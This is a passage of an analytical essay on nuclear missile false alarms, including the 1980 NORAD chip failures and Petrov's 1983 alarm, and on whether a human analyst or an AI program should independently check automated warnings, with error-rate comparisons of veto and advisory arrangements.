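The investigators traced both alarms to a chip costing 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. That explains displays of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, but not the six missiles shown at the Pentagon on 6 June or the 9,000 shown for a few seconds at the backup post during an earlier failure on 28 May. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD hadn't been able to make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

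Computer specialists needed recorded data and a deliberate rerun to find the chip. The duty officers didn't need that diagnosis to reject the warning, much as a reactor crew using symptom-based procedures can protect the core without knowing what has broken.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet alarm is much less well documented. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile warning forces, confirmed in the 1990s that it had happened. But nearly everything known about what the duty commander, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw and thought comes from interviews he gave years later. David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov, tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

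Petrov was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, a station south of Moscow that received data from the satellites watching American missile fields. The approximate sequence on 26 September 1983 was as follows:

- At about a quarter past midnight a siren sounded, and the computer reported a missile launch from the United States with high reliability.
- Petrov's staff checked the system and found no fault. Operators watching the satellite's optical image couldn't see a missile. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.
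- Within the next few minutes the computer reported four more launches, and its warning changed to a missile attack.
- About five minutes after the first siren, Petrov settled on his judgment that the launches were false.
- Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he felt sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

Petrov had only weak information to check the alarm against. The optical operators might have missed a real launch, and it was too early for Soviet radars to detect anything over the horizon. He also reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system had gone into service with faults. He later put his confidence at about 50-50.

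Stanislav Petrov described himself as an engineer and analyst who worked on the system's software and instructions and took command of a shift a few times a month, rather than as a regular duty commander. No published duty roster or personnel record seems to confirm how often he did so. His general description is plausible and would explain why he knew the system's faults so well, but not every detail in his interviews is reliable. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, though published biographies say he trained at a military engineering college in Kyiv.

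If Petrov's account of his job is right, he had an STA's background but was doing a shift supervisor's work. His position was close to that of a dual-role STA, except that he didn't hand command to somebody else when the alarm began. It resembled the arrangement the NRC preferred for nuclear plants, in which the person in charge of the shift is also the engineer. He had been in charge since before the first siren, so he didn't come to the problem fresh. His case supports the view that technical knowledge can help a commander resist a wrong diagnosis, but it isn't an example of an independent analyst rescuing a crew.

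The dual role also had a familiar drawback. Investigators criticized Petrov for not filling in the log during the alarm, and he replied that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

Petrov couldn't launch missiles, though popular accounts often give him the power to start a war. He reported on whether the warning was valid, and his superiors and the political leaders would have had to decide what to do. Confirming the attack would have been extremely dangerous, but nobody can say how they would have reacted.

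Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellite's false alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the designers had tried to prevent this by having the satellites view the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections would have to pass through a lot of atmosphere. That night the sun, the clouds and the satellite happened to line up so that the reflection reached the sensor anyway. In both American cases the sensors were right and the computers were wrong, so an officer at SAC could check the warning against the sensors. Petrov had to doubt the sensor itself, because the error was in what it had detected.

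Every officer who dismissed these warnings was right, but no attack was ever under way, so someone who rejected every warning automatically would have done just as well. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who were confused on 3 June could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. These episodes can't settle that question, because they tested only whether officers could dismiss a false warning, and an analyst would also have to recognize a real one.

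### What NORAD changed

NORAD first made the other command posts less dependent on its computers. They kept open a secure telephone line, known as "Voice Tell", so that an officer could immediately override a false display. NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

The later changes addressed the specific failures. The line-checking message no longer looked like an attack warning, and new software compared outgoing messages with the data that had gone into them. A new display showed NORAD what it was sending. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. The Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, the kind of facility NORAD had asked for before the 1979 alarm.

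SAC also changed its rules so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Budura records that SAC would wait for NORAD to express enough confidence in the warning, or for direct data from the sensors. These rules would probably have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 and 6 June, but they would also cause some delay in a real attack.

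Neither Hart and Goldwater nor GAO mentions a new post for judging whether warnings were valid. The nearest equivalent is a position at Cheyenne Mountain devoted solely to test control. In *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*, a recent article for the US Space Force, Willoughby quotes Tom Cook, a support chief, who describes how a test tape once ended up on the live system. According to the article, the position was created to prevent a repeat. NORAD's successors at the centre still have it, and its holder makes sure that all testing happens in a separate environment.

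The test controller protects the system's integrity before an alarm but has no role in judging one. The article doesn't say when the job began, and Cook's version of the 1979 alarm is the tape story that the National Security Archive disputes. The centre's ordinary crews are a little closer to analysts, because they constantly monitor the health of the warning system and leave decisions about the data to others. But they also run the system, for which they train for six to nine months and must know 225 checklists.

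The senators did recommend keeping one separation, between deciding whether the country was under attack and responding to it. Some officers wanted a single commander to manage all the warning equipment, and SAC was an obvious candidate. Hart and Goldwater thought the same person should not be responsible for both decision and response, because the two jobs involved different considerations and would both have to be done under terrible pressure. Everyone they asked agreed, but they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. The case of SAC's controller supports their view, because protecting the bombers gave him a good reason to act on a warning he might not believe.

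### Can a safeguard cause the failure?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. Each addition makes the system more complicated and harder to understand. Backups that look independent can fail for the same reason, and people who trust them may take more risks. Sagan also thought officials had learned too little from the false alarms because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. He warned that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

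Tests and responses to alarms caused some of the problems in the American incidents. The 1979 warning came from a test of the computers, and a message meant to check the lines carried the June 1980 warnings. NORAD set off the second June alarm while investigating the first. On 3 June, the conference meant to close the incident led to an aircraft taking off.

Brown answered that "human safeguards" had worked. He warned Carter to expect more false alerts from other causes, but was sure that people reading the sensor data would prevent any irreversible action. Todd La Porte and other researchers who study organizations with very good safety records argue more generally that overlapping checks by well-trained people can produce a reliable system from unreliable parts.

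Brown had good evidence for the narrower claim that direct sensor data exposed the errors. Without that data, SAC would have had only NORAD's word by telephone that NORAD's own computer was wrong. The sensor data was also a form of redundancy, and it helped because the faulty equipment hadn't affected it. The software installed after 3 June was another check inside the same chain, and it failed three days later. Sagan's warning applies more strongly to safeguards like that software, though even a good safeguard helps only if officers have time to use it. Brown's certainty that nothing irreversible could happen went well beyond what three or four peacetime alarms could show.

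Adding a person as a safeguard can also reduce safety. In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan pointed out that people may take less care when they expect somebody else to catch a problem. A duty officer with an analyst at the next desk might check the sensors less carefully, and the analyst might assume the duty officer had checked them.

In 1985, GAO reported that false events were still occurring at NORAD, and that its computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently. These differences made a single programming error less likely to mislead every command post. But they also meant that two command posts could see different versions of a real attack, and officers would have had only a few minutes to work out which was right.

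## What an independent analyst would need in an automated warning centre

Nobody appears to have published a test of an independent analyst in a missile warning centre, so any claim about how one would perform is inferred from nuclear plants and a handful of false alarms. The analyst's performance matters more as software takes over more of the work, because a crew that leaves more of the interpreting to software will have done less thinking of its own when the software is wrong. US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, but human operators still interpret the information and assess the threat, according to Agahi's 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

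The plant record suggests seven conditions for a useful analyst. A warning centre could probably meet all of them, but meeting some would make others harder to meet.

### Being there and seeing the data

An analyst would have to be on watch already when an alarm began. An on-call STA had ten minutes to reach the control room, but on 3 June 1980 SAC's controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft in less than two minutes. Keeping an analyst on watch at all times would take five or six people for each centre. Their pay would be small compared with the cost of a warning satellite, but finding enough good people might be as hard as it was for the utilities.

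Constant presence makes it harder for the analyst to stay independent. After a night with the crew, the analyst knows which radar they distrust and shares their expectations. The advisors in the Halden simulator research sat with the crew and fell into groupthink. The centre could put the analyst in the next room and copy the French plants, where the safety engineer and the shift manager assess the plant separately before they compare conclusions. The analyst would record a judgment on the warning before hearing the crew's.

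Putting the analyst in a separate room might add half a minute, which a centre could spare for an ICBM but perhaps not for a missile from a nearby submarine. The delay is probably worth accepting to keep the analyst's judgement independent, because an analyst who has absorbed the crew's view adds little.

Second, the analyst would need data that hasn't passed through the system under suspicion. At Oconee, the people checking a pipe relied on the same wrong label as the people who had sealed it. American officers avoided this problem in 1979 and 1980 because some satellite and radar data reached them directly.

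Newer software could make such a check harder. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was looking for a program to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The unit wanted results displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The project concerns missile defence in general, and Peck doesn't link it to nuclear warning. But any centre that used such a program would have to keep some sources separate, or the analyst would have nothing to check it against.

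Nobody can read a satellite's unprocessed output in two minutes, so the analyst needs some software too, and the centre must decide how much processing to accept. One compromise would be a plain display for each type of sensor, built by a different team, that shows how many objects the sensor has detected and whether it is working. That would have exposed both American errors. It would not have helped Petrov, whose satellite had detected real light. He needed a second kind of sensor, but the Soviet radars couldn't yet detect missiles that far away.

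### Knowledge, practice and time to think

The engineer at Catawba recognized the danger partly because he remembered an NRC notice about similar accidents. Petrov knew that his satellites had gone into service with faults. A warning centre could give its analysts the lesser-known half of the STA's job by having them study every false event and software change during quiet hours. At the 1980 rate of a dozen missile display conferences a day, they would have far more to study than an engineer at a plant.

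This takes years to learn, and military officers usually change posts every few years. A centre might have to choose between an officer who understands command but will soon leave and a civilian specialist who will stay but has less standing with the crew. Engineers eventually traced the 1980 alarms to a chip, but they may be unable to explain why software trained on examples misread a particular signal. The analyst would at least need a record of the conditions in which the software had gone wrong before.

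Knowing too much about faults can also be dangerous, because an analyst who can list 40 ways for the system to fail may mistake a real attack for one of them.

The analyst should also train with the crew, as the NRC's staff advised for STAs. Warning centres already hold exercises, so they could arrange this, but choosing the scenarios is difficult. If the analyst's doubts are right in every exercise, the crew will learn to dismiss any warning the analyst questions. Many of the scenarios should therefore involve a real attack, including some that the analyst wrongly doubts.

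Keeping the analyst free of other duties might be harder in a warning centre than in a plant. The STA at Dresden ended up on the telephone, and the one at Vermont Yankee led the fire brigade. Much of the response to a missile warning is a telephone conference, and everyone on the line will want to talk to the person who understands the data best. The centre would have to assign somebody else to brief the conference. It would also have to pay for an analyst who seems to have too little to do on most shifts, and avoid giving him any job he couldn't drop at once.

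### Who the analyst works for

An advisor who reports outside the operations department, as some STAs did, may be more objective but less welcome to the crew. A warning centre's analysts could report to a technical office elsewhere, so that the watch commander wouldn't control their promotions. During an alarm they would still speak directly to the commander.

That office shouldn't also buy the warning software, since its staff would then have a reason to defend it. It also shouldn't answer to the commander of the bombers. Hart and Goldwater wanted one group to decide whether an attack was under way and another to decide how to respond, and the same reasoning applies to an analyst. The armed forces would have to judge how much distance the crews would tolerate. An outsider of low rank might also find it hard to interrupt a colonel.

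For that reason the analyst also needs a defined right to be heard. The outsider who solved the problem at Crystal River was a superintendent, and an analyst would probably have less standing. An advisor at a plant has time to win an argument, but the 1979 threat assessment conference reached its verdict in under six minutes. A warning centre would need to settle in advance who must listen to the analyst, when, and what happens if the analyst and the crew disagree.

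### A veto or a right to advise?

Suppose the crew and the analyst each accept 5% of false warnings and dismiss 5% of real ones. The centre reports an attack only if both think the warning is real, so the analyst has a veto.

If their errors are independent, they both accept a false warning 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), a twentieth of the rate for either alone. But either can also veto a real warning. Both accept a real one 90.25% of the time (95% of 95%), so the centre dismisses the other 9.75%, nearly twice the rate for either alone.

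The alternative is a right to advise, where the crew decides but looks again whenever the analyst disagrees. Suppose the crew then reaches the right answer 80% of the time. The next table uses Swain and Guttmann's levels of dependence and assumes that each judge is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| Dependence between crew and analyst | Veto: false warnings accepted | Veto: real warnings dismissed | Advice: errors of each kind |
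|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.2% |
| Low | 0.5% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Moderate | 0.9% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| High | 2.6% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Complete | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The two veto columns always add up to 10%, the same as for the crew alone. In this example, then, a veto only trades one kind of error for the other, and dependence makes the trade smaller. Someone who thinks a false attack report is far worse than a missed attack might still want a veto.

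Advice can reduce both error rates, but only if the crew's second look is right more than half the time. At 50% accuracy, both rates stay at 5% even with a fully independent analyst. The second look also takes time. Independent judges would disagree on 9.5% of warnings, and if the crew had no time to reconsider, it would act on its first view and gain nothing from the advice.

The rarity of real attacks matters too. Suppose that one serious warning in 1,000 is real. The chance that an attack is under way, once the judges have accepted the warning, would be:

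- about 2% if the crew alone accepts it;
- about 3% if the crew and a highly dependent analyst both accept it;
- about 27% if the crew and an independent analyst both accept it.

The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true figure would be higher during a crisis. But the example shows that an analyst who often copies the crew adds little evidence by agreeing with it. Even if two independent judges agreed, the attack would still be less likely than not.

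In the American process of 1980, NORAD's commander assessed warnings but had no power to launch anything. An analyst's veto in the warning centre would have kept a possibly real warning from the people whose job was to weigh it. It would make more sense to let the commander overrule the analyst but require him to report the disagreement and the reason for it. In the example, the judges are exactly as likely to disagree about a real warning as about a false one, so a president who is told they disagree can infer that their judgments have added nothing to what was already known, which he could not infer from a single combined verdict.

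The analyst could also have the power to hold back a report for a fixed time, perhaps until a radar should have picked up the missiles. A mistaken objection would then delay a real warning instead of suppressing it. The delay would be reasonable for an ICBM but much riskier for a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Officers judging a warning have minutes, while a reactor crew may have hours. Swain and Guttmann's handbook assumes help from an STA only after 15 minutes, and an ICBM arrives in about 30. A warning centre that copied the plant model too closely would get its second opinion after half the missile's flight time had passed. Duty officers have spotted false warnings much faster than that, but they were looking for inconsistencies between displays, which is easier than working out what has gone wrong in a reactor.

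Unlike reactor operators, officers in a warning centre also face an opponent who may try to deceive them. An attacker might insert false tracks, blind a sensor or disguise a real attack as a familiar malfunction. He could also cause small false alarms until officers became used to dismissing them. An analyst who was good at finding faults might then be the easiest person in the room to fool. The percentages in the example are based on accidental errors, but an opponent would choose a deception that misled both judges. Their errors would therefore be more correlated in an attack than they had seemed in peacetime.

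Missile warning has no equivalent of symptom-based procedures, or of shutting down a confusing NuScale module and leaving it to cool. Waiting may be disastrous if the warning is real, and so may launching if it is false. Starting the bombers' engines is a partial substitute because the crews can switch them off. Submarines that would survive an attack help more, because a president who can retaliate later doesn't have to trust the first report. But these are decisions about forces, which an analyst in a warning centre cannot make.

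The greatest obstacle is the shortage of real events. The NRC could study plant emergencies in which crews had been right and wrong, but nobody has ever had to recognize a nuclear missile attack, so there is no record for estimating how often a crew would dismiss one. Exercises are only a limited substitute. A crew that dismissed 5% of attacks would still get through 60 simulated ones without a mistake about one time in 20. Proving that an analyst had improved on that rate would take many more simulations, and the participants would know that no missiles were coming.

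The lack of time strengthens the case for having the analyst there from the start, and the threat of deception strengthens the case for separate data. But the lack of evidence about real attacks counts heavily against a veto, because nobody could check how many real warnings it would stop.

### What officials have said about AI in warning and command

US officials have said more about who may order a nuclear attack than about who should judge a warning. In a defence authorization act that President Biden signed in December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That principle applies after the president has decided, and does not specify how many people should examine the warning beforehand or what they should see.

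General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor, gave Congress a similar assurance in March 2025. He said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A single watch officer reading an AI assessment would fit that description.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Bessent also said people should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI" ("super intelligence"), the administration's term for AI. He is not responsible for nuclear forces, and he didn't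 explain what human involvement would require.

China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

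Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but didn't mention AI, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

None of these statements provides for a separate human analyst. Unpublished military operating instructions might provide for one, but nothing these officials said requires it. Human involvement doesn't ensure an independent check, as the nuclear plants showed. At Dresden, the supervisor ordered the steam valves opened, and nobody was in a position to question him.

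The Pentagon's September request comes closest to mentioning such a person. Peck reports that it asked for alerts with a confidence score that could support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the first arrangement, a person normally has to review the software's output before anyone acts on it. In the second, a person supervises and can step in. But an analyst who starts from the software's alert and confidence score is part of the warning process, which makes him more like the plant's operator than its STA. The request also allows workflows with no analyst.

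Some arms control groups outside government want more detailed commitments. The standfirst to the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, calls in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new fail-safe review that takes account of AI. Such a review would be a natural place to ask whether each warning centre has someone who can check the software without relying on it.

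### Should the second judge be a machine?

A machine would meet several of the conditions more easily than a person. It would be present from the first second, wouldn't be sent to answer the telephone, and would have no career at stake. It could also examine far more sensor data than an analyst could in the same two minutes.

Agahi describes three ways AI might help check a warning. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, as in software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a faulty instrument. The third is the most relevant to past false alarms, but a checking program would also have to monitor the computers and communications, where the American faults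 occurred.

A program would also be easier to test than a human crew. A centre could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and false alarms overnight, which would greatly reduce the problem of small samples. Realism would still be a problem, because people would have written the simulations and an attacker might do something they hadn't imagined.

Agahi's main objection is that a system that detects launches well may not understand the political and military context that determines whether a launch is a threat. Designers could supply much of that context, since a current AI model can read diplomatic reports and news as well as radar tracks. But there are no examples of real nuclear attacks to show whether it weighs the context correctly. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. A program could produce the same argument, but neither its designers nor the crew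 would know how far to trust it.

Agahi also warns against relying too much on automated assessments. She cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It is a reminder that people can act on an assessment without adequately checking the intelligence behind it. It doesn't show how an AI would perform in a warning centre, because choosing a target is a different task from judging a missile warning.

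The most serious objection to using a program as the independent analyst in an automated centre is that the first assessment is already partly automated. A second program trained on similar data, or fed by the same sensors, might make the same mistake, so its agreement might add very little evidence. Installing the same program at every command post would also remove the protection that differences between the posts' computers gave in the 1980s.

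The crew may also copy the machine. An officer can ask a colleague what he is looking at and argue with him, but a score of 97% on a screen gives the officer less to question. If officers usually accept the score, the centre effectively loses their independent judgment. The crew could guard against this by recording its own judgment before seeing the score, as it would with a human analyst.

Unlike a machine, a human analyst gets tired, may have learned the same habits as the crew, and takes five or six salaries to keep on duty around the clock. But an analyst can notice something outside the data, such as a technician who has just started a test, and can telephone the radar station. A person is also likely to make different mistakes from software, which is a reason to have a person check software's judgement.

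It may be best to have a program look for faults and a person judge what they mean. The program could report that a radar shows nothing where the main display shows 200 missiles, or that an outgoing message doesn't match the data behind it. NORAD added a simple version of the message check after the 1980 alarms. The analyst would then decide whether the discrepancy was a reason to doubt the warning, and tell the commander. The program would have no veto, since an attacker who learned to trigger its fault reports could use a veto to block a real warning.

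A centre could test independent analysis without changing how it handles live warnings. During routine conferences and exercises, the program and a human analyst would each record a judgment before seeing the crew's, and the crew would not see theirs. After a year or two, the centre could count how often each had been wrong when the crew was wrong. That would directly measure the dependence between their errors and the crew's, at least for harmless launches and simulated attacks.
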